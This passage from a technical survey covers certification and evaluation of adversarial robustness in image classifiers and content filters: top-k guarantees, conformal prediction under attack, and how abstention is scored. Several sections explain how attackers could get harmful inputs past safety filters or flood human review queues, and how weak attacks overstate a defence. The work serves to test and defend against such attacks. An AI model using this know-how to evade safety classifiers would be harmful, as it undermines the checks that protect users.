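Smoothing needs thousands of runs per input, whereas Leino and Fredrikson's network certifies an input in one run. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, the most that a quantity can change per unit of distance moved. Let L_ji be this constant for the gap between the scores f_j and f_i. Within a distance ε, the gap can shrink by at most εL_ji. For each k up to K, the network computes

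m_k = the smallest value of f_j − f_i − εL_ji, for j in the top k and i outside it.

If m_k is positive, no outside label can enter the top k. The network uses the largest of m_1 to m_K, called m. In the three rows above, εL_ji is 2 for every pair, and m is 1, 1 and −0.5. The network's extra output for abstaining has a score equal to the top score minus m, so it has the highest score exactly when m is negative. Including this output in training pushes the network to widen whichever margin is easiest to secure.

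A good value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the maximum stretch of each layer gives a valid limit, but often a very loose one, so the network abstains more than it needs to. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that standard networks without attention layers have a finite Lipschitz constant. It is harder to build one whose constant is known and small enough to give useful radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this in *LipNeXt* with layers that preserve distances, and scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they improved certified accuracy at ε = 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. Their measure covers only the first guess, although the relaxed rule needs only the same margins.

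### Results under the relaxed rules

Leino and Fredrikson compared networks trained for ordinary robustness with networks trained for relaxed robustness, all at ε = 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite pictures in ten land-use classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The figures are averages over ten runs, except those for the ordinary Tiny-ImageNet network, which come from an earlier paper.

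| Dataset | Rule | Certified accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Ordinary | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.224 | 0.639 | 0.346 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.537 |

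Each network is scored by the rule it was trained for. An input counts toward a relaxed network's score if the true label is anywhere in the longest guaranteed list, even when a shorter list is also guaranteed. The gains therefore combine the effect of a more lenient rule with any real improvement in the network. A network that always returned the same three EuroSAT classes would reject nothing and score 30% if the classes were equally common. Scoring both networks by both rules would separate the two effects, but the paper reports only part of this comparison. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a top-1 guarantee to 5% of the inputs that the ordinary network rejected. The paper does not report how many inputs lost their top-1 guarantee.

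A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy divided by the share of inputs accepted gives the fraction of guaranteed lists that contain the true label. Under the relaxed rule, this fraction rises from 94% to 98% on EuroSAT but falls from 62% to 50% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though the lists can be up to five times as long. The relaxed network accepts many more inputs on Tiny-ImageNet, and its lists for the additional inputs often omit the true label.

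The relaxed rule is easiest to justify when a picture has more than one reasonable label. The ordinary EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the highway pictures, and the relaxed network certified 72% of those. Many showed a road through a field or a neighbourhood, and the guaranteed list paired "highway" with "annual crop" or "residential buildings".

### Does the certificate need the true label?

Leino and Fredrikson object that Jia and colleagues compute the radius for the true label, which is unknown once the classifier is in use. They consider using the smallest radius among all k labels on the list instead, but that would guarantee that the list does not change, which is the stricter requirement they have already rejected.

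The objection is correct about the procedure, but it does not make the reported accuracies meaningless. Every accuracy figure needs true labels, including Leino and Fredrikson's own, but a deployed system has to provide its guarantee without them. The theorem of Jia and colleagues allows this because it holds for any label. A system could compute a separate radius for each label in its top k and return those with a radius of at least r. Each returned label will stay in the top k under any change smaller than r. The true label is returned exactly when its radius is at least r, and the share of test inputs where this happens is the certified top-k accuracy that Jia and colleagues report. The sampling limits must then hold for all k labels at once, which for 1,000 classes and k = 5 means 1,005 limits instead of 1,000. This reduces the radius by a negligible amount.

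The two guarantees still differ in the third row of the three-class table, where the relaxed top-2 rule abstains but a separate guarantee for each label can certify that "leopard" will remain in the top two. Leino and Fredrikson's guarantee is stronger because it also keeps outside labels off the list. The per-label guarantee may be enough for a user who reads the list as a set of suggestions and wants the good ones to stay on it, but a user needs the stronger guarantee if some labels would be dangerous additions.

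A filter that blocks whenever a harmful label appears in its top k can certify the label that triggered the block. Both methods' guarantees apply within a certified radius of the input the filter receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than that radius, the guarantee also covers the original input.

### Naming the confusions that don't matter

The relaxed top-K rule accepts any grouping of labels, including "leopard" with "sofa". Leino and Fredrikson's second rule, affinity robustness, lets the designer specify affinity sets, which are groups of labels that an attacker may swap without doing much harm. The network must guarantee a fixed top-k list for some k, and the whole list must fit inside one affinity set.

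On CIFAR-100, the affinity sets were the dataset's own 20 groups of five related classes. Certified accuracy was 0.323, roughly halfway between that of the ordinary and relaxed networks. On EuroSAT, allowing any class to be confused with "highway" and "river" gave 0.798, and also allowing confusion between the two kinds of crop gave 0.819. A third test used synthetic data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five instructions, from hard left to hard right. Each affinity set was a pair of neighbouring instructions, so an attacker might change "left" to "hard left" but never to "right". The network certified inputs in milliseconds, whereas an earlier method based on formal verification averaged 7.6 hours for each input it certified.

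For a content filter, one affinity set could contain all the harmful categories and another only "harmless". Suppose again that the attacker can change any gap by up to 2 points. Affinity robustness accepts an input that scores 5 for "weapons", 4.5 for "fraud" and 1 for "harmless", with "weapons" and "fraud" as its guaranteed list. The attacker may be able to reverse their order, but a filter that acts on its first guess blocks the input either way. If the scores of "fraud" and "harmless" are swapped, the relaxed top-2 rule still accepts the input, with "weapons" and "harmless" as the list, and counts it as correct if the true label is "weapons". But the attacker can now put "harmless" first and get the input past the filter. Affinity robustness rejects this input because no affinity set contains both labels.

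This is still stricter than necessary for the filter. With scores of 5 for "weapons", 3.5 for "fraud" and 2.5 for "harmless", no list is fixed, so the network abstains. But "harmless" can never overtake "weapons", so the filter would always block. A direct certificate would compare the highest harmful score with the score for "harmless", regardless of the order of the harmful categories.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of comparison for smoothed classifiers. A table lists which wrong labels count as serious errors for each true class, and the radius compares the top label only with the strongest of those. Suppose "weapons" gets 45% of the votes, "fraud" 35% and "harmless" 20%, with σ = 0.5. The ordinary radius is 0.06, because "fraud" is close behind. Counting only "harmless" as a serious error raises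 it to 0.18. Merging "weapons" and "fraud" into "harmful" before counting votes gives the merged label 80% and a radius of 0.42. The list of serious errors depends on the true class, so the problem of the unknown label returns. Here the predicted label can be used instead, because once a filter has predicted any harmful category, the only serious error is a change to "harmless".

Xin and colleagues scored all their networks by the same rule, so their comparison shows the effect of training. On CIFAR-10, with one confusion penalized and a radius of 0.5, their method certified 92.4% of the relevant inputs, against 50% to 58% for networks trained for general robustness. Overall accuracy was about the same. On pictures of skin lesions, where they penalized calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse, the certified share was only 34.4%. Recall was 41.3% even without an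 attack, so most malignant lesions were missed.

Merging labels is a drawback when someone needs the more specific label. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies "human" when the votes are split between "rider" and "person", and notes that plain certified accuracy ignores the information lost. Merging matters little for a filter that blocks weapons and fraud alike, but a moderator who must tell users which policy they broke needs the specific category.

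### Newer certificates for filters

Recent certification work relevant to filters mostly concerns yes-or-no verdicts. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reviews smoothing and still cites work from 2020 for the extension to top-k classes.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify "unsafe" verdicts on pairs of text and image, which can be harmful together even when each half is harmless alone. Separate certificates for the two halves don't combine, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the joint verdict. Their theorem covers limited changes to the text and the image together. The filter blocks a pair when p, the share of "unsafe" votes, exceeds a threshold τ, which they set well below one half. If only the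 image changes, the radius is σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

This is the top-k formula from the ImageNet discussion with τ in place of 1/(k + 1), so lowering the threshold increases the radius just as raising k does. With 80% of votes for "unsafe" and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 at τ = 0.5 and 1.06 at τ = 0.1. But at τ = 0.1 the filter also blocks every harmless input with more than a tenth of its votes for "unsafe". Comparing radii, like comparing recall, is therefore useful only between filters with the same false-positive rate.

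Text filters raise a further problem because it isn't obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, work instead with the list of numbers from which a classifier computes its final score. They trained three toxicity classifiers, drew boxes around these numbers for 10,000 toxic prompts, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless, which they call safety holes. They can't turn a point back into text, so some of these holes may not correspond to any possible prompt. The boxes can also include harmless prompts, for which a low score is correct. In a test on new prompts, a large share of the harmless ones fell inside the single box for one classifier, GPT-2.

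## Answer sets of varying size and the option to abstain

A score threshold can return one label for an easy picture and ten for a hard one. The earlier argument for thresholds over fixed lists assumed correct probabilities, but neural networks' probabilities are often wrong. Conformal prediction sets the threshold in a way that works even then. A classifier can also abstain when it has no reliable answer. Both options need a score that doesn't reward a classifier for listing every label or for never answering.

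### How examples fix the threshold

The tester sets aside a calibration set of n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. In the simplest version that *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes, a label's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives it, so a high score for the true label means the classifier did badly. The tester sorts the true labels' scores from low to high and sets the threshold q to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. For a new input, the answer set contains every label with a score of at most q.

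With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For the invented leopard photograph in the first section, the set is "leopard" and "jaguar" before the attack, and "jaguar", "leopard" and "sofa" after it.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose answer set contains the true label. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The true label's score on the new input is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which reaches the same coverage with larger sets.

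The guarantee is an average, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input. If 1% of a filter's inputs are harmful, the filter can miss all of them and still have 99% coverage. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found that coverage also fell short among very large answer sets on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes. Sets with more than 100 labels had coverage of only 59% to 85%, depending on the model family, against a target of 90%. Few sets were this large, but the result is a reason to abstain when one is.

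### Why an attack breaks the guarantee

An attacker alters the new input but not the calibration examples, so the new input is no longer exchangeable with them. The attack raises the true label's score, often above q. Gendler and colleagues set a coverage target of 90% and measured coverage under attack of 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

Coverage can also fall without any change to pixels. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) put four language models under unanimous pressure to accept a wrong answer, again with a 90% coverage target. Coverage fell to between 61% and 74% for three of them, even though each model had its own threshold, and stayed near 90% for the fourth, Gemma. The pressure lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.15 in Gemma and by 0.75 in Qwen, the worst affected.

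Gendler and colleagues restore the guarantee by raising the threshold. Suppose an alteration of size δ or less can raise any label's score by at most M. A true label that scored at most q on the original input then scores at most q + M on the altered one, so a threshold of q + M preserves the 1 − α guarantee. M is unknown for an ordinary network, so they use randomized smoothing. They average each label's score over noisy copies of the input and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. An alteration of size δ can change the result by at most δ/σ, so M = δ/σ.

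Their experiments use σ = 2δ, so M is 0.5. If the original threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.85, the raised one corresponds to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.85) + 0.5), or 0.94. A label then needs an average probability of only 0.06 to enter the set, instead of 0.15. If the attacked leopard's probabilities were averages over noisy copies, the set would grow from three labels to four, leaving out only "school bus".

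Under attack, coverage with the raised threshold was slightly above 90% on all three datasets. Most of the recovery came from the smoothing and from training the classifiers on noisy pictures, which together brought coverage to 87% to 88% with the original threshold. Raising the threshold added the last few percentage points and made the coverage provable.

However, the proof needs exact averages, and Gendler and colleagues estimated them from 64 to 256 noisy copies without allowing for sampling error. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) added this allowance, but the corrected method often returned every label, as *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in a second theorem, which was meant to give the lowest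 coverage an attack could cause if the threshold stayed the same. The theorem used the calibration scores both to set the threshold and to estimate this lowest coverage. Massena and colleagues use a fresh set of examples for the estimate instead.

### How far the sets have shrunk

Much of the work since then has tried to keep the guarantee while using smaller sets and less computation. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, record only whether each noisy copy's score passes a cut-off. Bounds on sampling error are tighter for yes-or-no counts than for averages, so about 150 copies per CIFAR-10 image are enough to keep the sets small. The best earlier method produced much larger sets with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet, with a 90% target, it returned all 1,000 labels even with 2,000 copies.

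Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy. They aim for more than 90% coverage on unaltered inputs, so that 90% remains after the worst attack within a radius r. The target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ), which is 96.3% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The table shows their results for a ResNet on ImageNet, with 90% coverage guaranteed under attack in every row.

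| Radius | Coverage without attack | Average set size | Sets with five labels or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 92.1% | 14 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 34 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 275 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the average set held 3.7 labels at radius 0.25 and all ten at 0.75. The guarantee is also an average over the random noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it. The main gain is speed. Running 5,000 ImageNet images through a large model took under three minutes, compared with about six hours for the method that needs 128 copies to match its set sizes.

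Massena and colleagues avoid noise by using networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how far a change to the image can move any score. On ImageNet, their sets held 111 labels on average and covered 97.4% of unaltered images. The smoothing method they compared against covered 100% by returning all 1,000 labels, and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 for theirs. However, their radius was only 0.02, and the single-copy method averages 14 labels even at 0.06. Those two results come from different networks, and the Lipschitz guarantee has the advantage of not depending on secret noise.

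*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies conformal prediction to filters that detect attacks in network traffic. One version computes the score only from features that the attacker's changes do not affect. The attack cannot change the score, so the original guarantee holds without raising the threshold. The method finds these features by experiment, so the guarantee depends on how accurately it identifies them.

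### Why coverage needs set size beside it

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that returning every label gives perfect coverage. Returning every label also gives perfect top-k accuracy. The last row of the table above would be the best if judged by coverage alone. Researchers in this field therefore report set size with coverage.

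The average set size can also mislead. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a method that always returns 100 labels with one that returns a single label for half of its inputs and every label for the rest. With 1,000 classes, the second method averages about 500 labels, but it is more useful because half of its answers are precise. They therefore also report how many sets are small and check that the small sets still have the promised coverage. *A Unified Perspective* reports that one method returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels in 6% of trials, but excludes those trials from the method's average set size. Including them could raise the average by up to 60 labels.

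Top-k accuracy is coverage with the set size fixed at k, so the same convention applies. A top-5 score should come with the number of classes, which determines the chance level. Set size also helps in comparing a top-k score with a conformal result. Jia and colleagues certified a top-5 accuracy of 62.8% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5. At the same radius and noise level, the single-copy method guarantees 90% coverage, about 27 points more, but its sets average 98 labels, about twenty times as many. Jia and colleagues also prove their result for each image, whereas the 90% is an average.

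For a filter, it is natural to calibrate on harmful examples only. To catch 90% of harmful inputs, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 90% of the harmful calibration examples reach, with the same small correction for n. Coverage then becomes recall, and the false-positive rate replaces set size. The guarantee does not limit false positives, and making it robust to attack increases them because it lowers the threshold for flagging.

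Zargarbashi and colleagues ran a similar test on street scenes, where the program had to mark all regions that might contain a pedestrian but could miss 15% of the pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the pictures. The program marked 19% of the picture area without protection against attack and 25% with it. With protection, at most about one marked pixel in sixteen belonged to a pedestrian.

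### Counting an abstention as a success

With only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", a set containing both is in effect an abstention, yet it counts as covered. Many studies of classifiers that can abstain likewise count an attacked input as handled if the classifier labels it correctly or abstains. The reasoning is that the attacker wanted a wrong answer and did not get one.

Write f(x) = ⊥ when the classifier abstains on x. Robust error with abstention is the share of inputs x, with true label y, for which at least one of these holds:

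- f(x) ≠ y, so the classifier mislabels the unaltered input or abstains on it;
- f(x′) is a wrong label, neither y nor ⊥, for some x′ within distance ε of x.

The first condition counts abstaining on a clean input as an error, while the second does not count abstaining on an altered input as one. Without the first condition, a classifier that abstained on everything would have no errors.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a related rule that needs no true labels. An alteration must either leave the prediction unchanged or make the defence withhold its approval. A test that takes less computation, calibrated much like a conformal threshold, replaces the full smoothing certificate. The test may approve a changed prediction on at most 5% of inputs on average. On ImageNet, at radius 0.14, it approved 56% of images with 2.3% false approvals, while the full certificate approved 70%.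 The certification step needed one run per image instead of 1,950. Because the 5% limit applies to all inputs, approved or not, a test that approved nothing would meet it. The share approved is therefore needed to interpret the false approval rate, just as set size is needed to interpret coverage.

### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn a classifier that is robust with abstention at distance ε into one that never abstains and is as robust at distance ε/2. Detecting an altered input and refusing to answer is therefore closer in difficulty to finding its true label than it seems.

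Given an altered input x′, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the old classifier labels without abstaining, and returns that label. Suppose the attacker moved the original x by at most ε/2, and x is not an error under the definition above. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the old classifier labels x correctly. Any other point z in the search is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x, and the old classifier either abstains on z or labels it correctly. Every label the search can return is therefore correct.

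The proof depends on the charge for abstaining on clean inputs. If the old classifier could abstain on x, the search might find nothing.

Searching every point around an image is far too slow in practice, so the reduction is mainly useful for checking published claims. If a detector supposedly stops 90% of attacks at some distance and wrongly rejects almost no clean images, a classifier with about 90% robust accuracy must exist at half that distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

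This does not strictly refute the 12 claims, because fast detectors might exist even if robust classifiers are too slow to run. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the old one, so anyone who believes the claims must also believe that the data are already enough for much better robust classification. It is more likely that most of the tests used attacks that were too weak.

### A charge that depends on the size of the change

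If a test never penalizes abstention on altered inputs, abstaining on an untouched photograph counts as an error, but abstaining after one pixel has changed does not. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this encourages classifiers to abstain on many slightly altered inputs that they could have labelled correctly. They penalize each abstention by an amount that stays the same or falls as the alteration grows.

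The usual measures are special cases. Setting the penalty for abstaining to 1 at every perturbation size gives ordinary robust error, which treats abstaining as equivalent to a wrong label. Setting it to 1 for unaltered inputs and 0 for all others gives robust error with abstention.

An invented test of 100 images shows how much the choice matters. Without an attack, the classifier labels 80 correctly, gets 5 wrong and abstains on 15. The attacker can force a wrong label on 20 of the 80. On another 40, the attacker can force an abstention but not a wrong label, and for 10 of those 40, an alteration of less than half the permitted size is enough to force the abstention. The attacker can also turn 5 of the original 15 abstentions into wrong labels.

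| Charge for abstaining | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| On unaltered inputs only | 40 |
| On alterations up to half the permitted size | 50 |
| On all inputs | 80 |

A paper could describe this classifier as 70% robust or 20% robust without any change in its behaviour. Chen and colleagues also propose a training method in which the classifier rejects inputs whose predictions are unstable. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under several different charges. This is better evidence than a gain under one charge, which might come from tuning the classifier to that charge.

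### What abstaining costs a content filter

After a filter abstains on an input, it must still block the input, let it pass or send it to a person. Suppose a filter receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful and under attack. It blocks 60% of the harmful inputs, abstains on 30% and passes 10%. Of the harmless inputs, it blocks 1% and abstains on 2%. Under the usual rule, the filter is counted as handling 90% of the attacks, even if the inputs it abstains on are later let through.

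| After abstaining | Recall | Harmless inputs blocked | Inputs for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 90% | 29,970 | 0 |
| Pass | 60% | 9,990 | 0 |
| Human review, if reviewers make no mistakes | 90% | 9,990 | 20,280 |

If the filter passes the inputs on which it abstains, the 30% in that group are successful attacks, and it is wrong to count them as defended. If the filter blocks them, counting them as defended is correct, but false alarms triple. Sending them to human reviewers avoids both problems, but people must read about 68 inputs for each harmful one they find, and real reviewers make mistakes. The same questions apply when a deployed guard returns a middle verdict such as "controversial".

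The penalty for abstaining on clean inputs also suits filters, as long as testers report abstentions on harmless and harmful inputs separately. A penalty that shrinks as the alteration grows suits them less well, because the input's true class and what the filter does after abstaining matter more than the size of the alteration. When abstaining means blocking, an abstention on a harmful input is a success whether the attacker changed one pixel or the whole picture. On a harmless input it is a false alarm, and any alteration is more likely to come from compression or cropping than from an attack.

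Tramèr's argument also applies, with a small change, to a filter that blocks whenever it abstains. Such a filter only has to stop attackers from getting harmful inputs through, which looks easier than resisting changes in both directions, but protection in one direction at distance ε implies protection in both at ε/2. Suppose the filter passes unaltered harmless inputs and blocks harmful ones under any alteration up to ε. To classify an input altered by at most ε/2, we can search within ε/2 of it for anything the filter passes, and answer "harmless" if we find something and "harmful" if we don't. If the original was harmless, the search can find the original itself. If the original was harmful, every point in the search is within ε of it, so the filter blocks them all. A filter said to provide one-way protection with few false alarms therefore deserves the same suspicion as Tramèr's detectors.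 The argument needs a measure of distance, so it is easier to apply to images than to reworded prompts.

Abstention also gives attackers something new to exploit. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to make answer sets as large as possible, whether or not they still contain the true label. If a filter sends every input with a large set to human reviewers, an attacker could use this method on harmless inputs to fill their queue. Coverage might stay at its target while harmful inputs wait longer for review.

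## Attack experiments that record where the true label ends up

In 2016, researchers were already reporting top-1 and top-5 accuracy side by side when they tested attacks on large image classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They let the attacker change each colour value by up to ε on a scale of 0 to 255. One attack takes a single large step towards the network's least likely label. The other two take many small steps, one towards that label and the other away from the true one.

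| Attack | Top-1, ε = 2 | Top-5, ε = 2 | Top-1, ε = 16 | Top-5, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 57.2% |
| Many steps, away from the true label | 31.4% | 43.1% | 25.9% | 28.8% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 49.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Without an attack, the network's accuracy was about 78% at top-1 and 94% at top-5. At ε = 16, the attacks in the first two rows left similar top-1 accuracy, but their top-5 accuracies were 28 points apart. When the network's first guess was wrong, the true label was in the top five on 39% of images under the one-step attack and 4% under the many-step attack aimed away from the true label. At ε = 2, the many-step attack aimed at the least likely label did more damage at top-1, but the one aimed away from the true label did more at top-5.

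Allowing five guesses helped little against a strong attack. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks, and at ε = 16 its top-5 accuracy was 91.4% against one-step attacks but 5.5% against a multi-step attack towards the least likely label.

Inception v3 is long out of date, so these figures are now of historical interest. The differences between the attacks come from their objectives, which matter just as much for newer networks.

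### Five attacks on one network

Zhang and Wu, in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, recorded the true label's position in more detail. They attacked photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. They used the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack to target a wrong label, and ran untargeted attacks with FGSM (fast gradient sign method), PGD (projected gradient descent) and MI-FGSM (a many-step FGSM with momentum). The columns from "Top 3" to "Top 100" give the share of true labels still in the top k after the attack.

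| Attack | Top-1 success | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 30 steps | 99.9% | 36.9% | 50.5% | 66.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 20.4 |
| C&W, 1,000 steps | 100% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 2.6 |
| FGSM, one step | 80.7% | 25.5% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12% | 34.7% | 43.9% | 306.5 |
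| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 32.3% | 404.4 |

The longer C&W run put the attacker's label first on every image, so ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was zero, but its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%. MI-FGSM was just as successful at top-1 and reduced top-5 accuracy to 1.9%.

Running the C&W attack for longer raised top-5 accuracy from 50.5% to 87.0%, although more computation normally lowers robust accuracy. The longer run was still better at what C&W is designed to do, which is to fool the network with as small a change as possible.

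### Why some attacks stop at the boundary

The C&W attack looks for a change δ that minimises

size of δ + λ × max(0, highest score among the other labels − target label's score),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is zero once the target label has the highest score. From then on, the attack can only improve by making the change smaller, which brings the image back towards the decision boundary, the point at which the first guess switches. The true label started with the highest score and the attack has no reason to push it further down, so it often ends up just below the target. A longer search finds a smaller change and gets closer to the boundary.

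The three untargeted attacks instead try to increase the network's cross-entropy loss on the true label, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. The loss has no upper limit, and cutting p from 1% to 0.5% raises it as much as cutting p from 100% to 50%. The attack can therefore keep raising the loss by lowering p, even after another label has become the most probable.

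The attacks also differ in how much they change the image. In a related test by Zhang and Wu, in which every attack had a target, the average size of the change was 0.52 for the longer C&W run and 17.6 for MI-FGSM, with colour values from 0 to 1. The contrast between 87.0% and 1.9% therefore reflects both a different objective and a change more than thirty times as large.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two by varying only the attack's objective. Every attack could change each colour value by at most 16/255 and ran for 20 steps, and the network was again ResNet-50.

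| Objective | Top-1 success | Average true-label rank |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the strongest wrong label and the true label | 100% | 391 |
| Cross-entropy on the true label | 100% | 753 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 100% | 1,000 |

Another table in the same paper gives 56 instead of 391 for the margin objective, so that figure is uncertain, but the order of the three is the same either way.

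The authors' own objective, relative cross-entropy, equals the average score of all labels minus the true label's score. In their example, a network gives the true label a probability of 64% and the other two labels 29% and 7%. The table below shows which way each objective pushes the three scores.

| Objective | True label (64%) | Second label (29%) | Third label (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
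| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The margin objective concentrates on raising one rival label above the true label, which is the quickest way to change the top prediction. Cross-entropy also gives the most weight to the strongest rival. Relative cross-entropy raises all the rivals equally, so the true label tends to fall below all of them. It can take longer to change the top prediction, but after 20 steps the true label ranked last among the 1,000 labels. This ResNet-50 therefore had essentially no top-k robust accuracy at k = 5, or even at k = 500.

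### Matching the attack to the rule

A top-k score from an attack built for top-1 can greatly overstate robustness. An attack, unlike a certificate, gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If the attack stops once the model's top prediction is wrong, that limit may be too loose to be much use for top-5 accuracy.

The remedy is to make the attack optimise the rule that the tester will report. For the top-k miss rule, a natural quantity to maximise is

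score of the kth-highest wrong label − score of the true label.

This quantity is positive if and only if at least k wrong labels outrank the true one. At k = 1 it is the ordinary margin. At k = 5 the attack counts as successful only when at least five wrong labels outrank the true one.

A filter might block a picture whenever "weapons" is among its top five labels. In a test with the C&W attack, it might appear to catch 87% of attacked weapon pictures. But a real attacker would know that pushing "weapons" out of first place isn't enough, and would keep altering the picture until the label was out of the top five.

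The same problem can arise when someone reuses leaderboard results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences launched in 2020, was designed to rank classifiers by the accuracy of their first guess under a set of attacks called AutoAttack. AutoAttack tries its attacks in turn and stops altering an image once one of them changes the first guess. This suits a top-1 ranking, but rescoring the same altered images at top-5 would overstate accuracy under attack.

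### A near miss that early stopping cannot explain

Some large gaps between top-1 and top-2 come from attacks that don't stop early. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 after training it on attacked images (adversarial training). The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Attack | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
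| FGSM, one step | 55.11% | 76.22% | 85.20% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.62% | 71.71% | 81.60% |

Under PGD, top-2 accuracy was 25 points higher than top-1 accuracy. This gap can't be explained by the attack stopping at the decision boundary, because PGD keeps lowering the true label's score after crossing it. When the first guess was wrong, the true label came second 47% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance if the nine remaining labels were in random order.

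A likelier explanation is that the limit on changes to the image often let the attack push the true label out of first place but not much further. Under the same limit, PGD reduced a ResNet-18 with normal training to 0% top-1 accuracy, so adversarial training had made the network much harder to fool. Yan and colleagues add that similar classes, such as "cat" and "dog", share features, so the network tends to give high scores to both. Robustness also varied a lot by class, with top-1 accuracy of 69.0% for "automobile" and 16.7% for "cat".

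The 71.71% is still an upper limit. PGD maximised cross-entropy, which favours the strongest rival, but a top-2 miss requires two rivals to score above the true label. An attack aimed at the second-strongest rival might do better. Yan and colleagues did not report one, so we don't know how much of the 25-point gap would remain.

The CIFS defence makes use of cases where the true label ranks just below the top prediction. It makes a preliminary prediction partway through the network and uses the top k labels to decide which internal features to strengthen or suppress. The network still outputs a single final label, which is scored at top-1. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, accuracy was 47.24% with k = 1, 51.23% with k = 2 and 49.91% with k = 3, compared with 46.62% for the ordinary network. Using the second label improved top-1 accuracy, so the benefit is visible without top-k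 scoring.

The attacker's objective also affected the score in this test. With k = 2, the defended network scored 54.96% when the attacker concentrated on the preliminary guess, and almost four points lower when the attacker could choose the most damaging mix of the preliminary and final guesses.

### Defences and the top-5 miss rule

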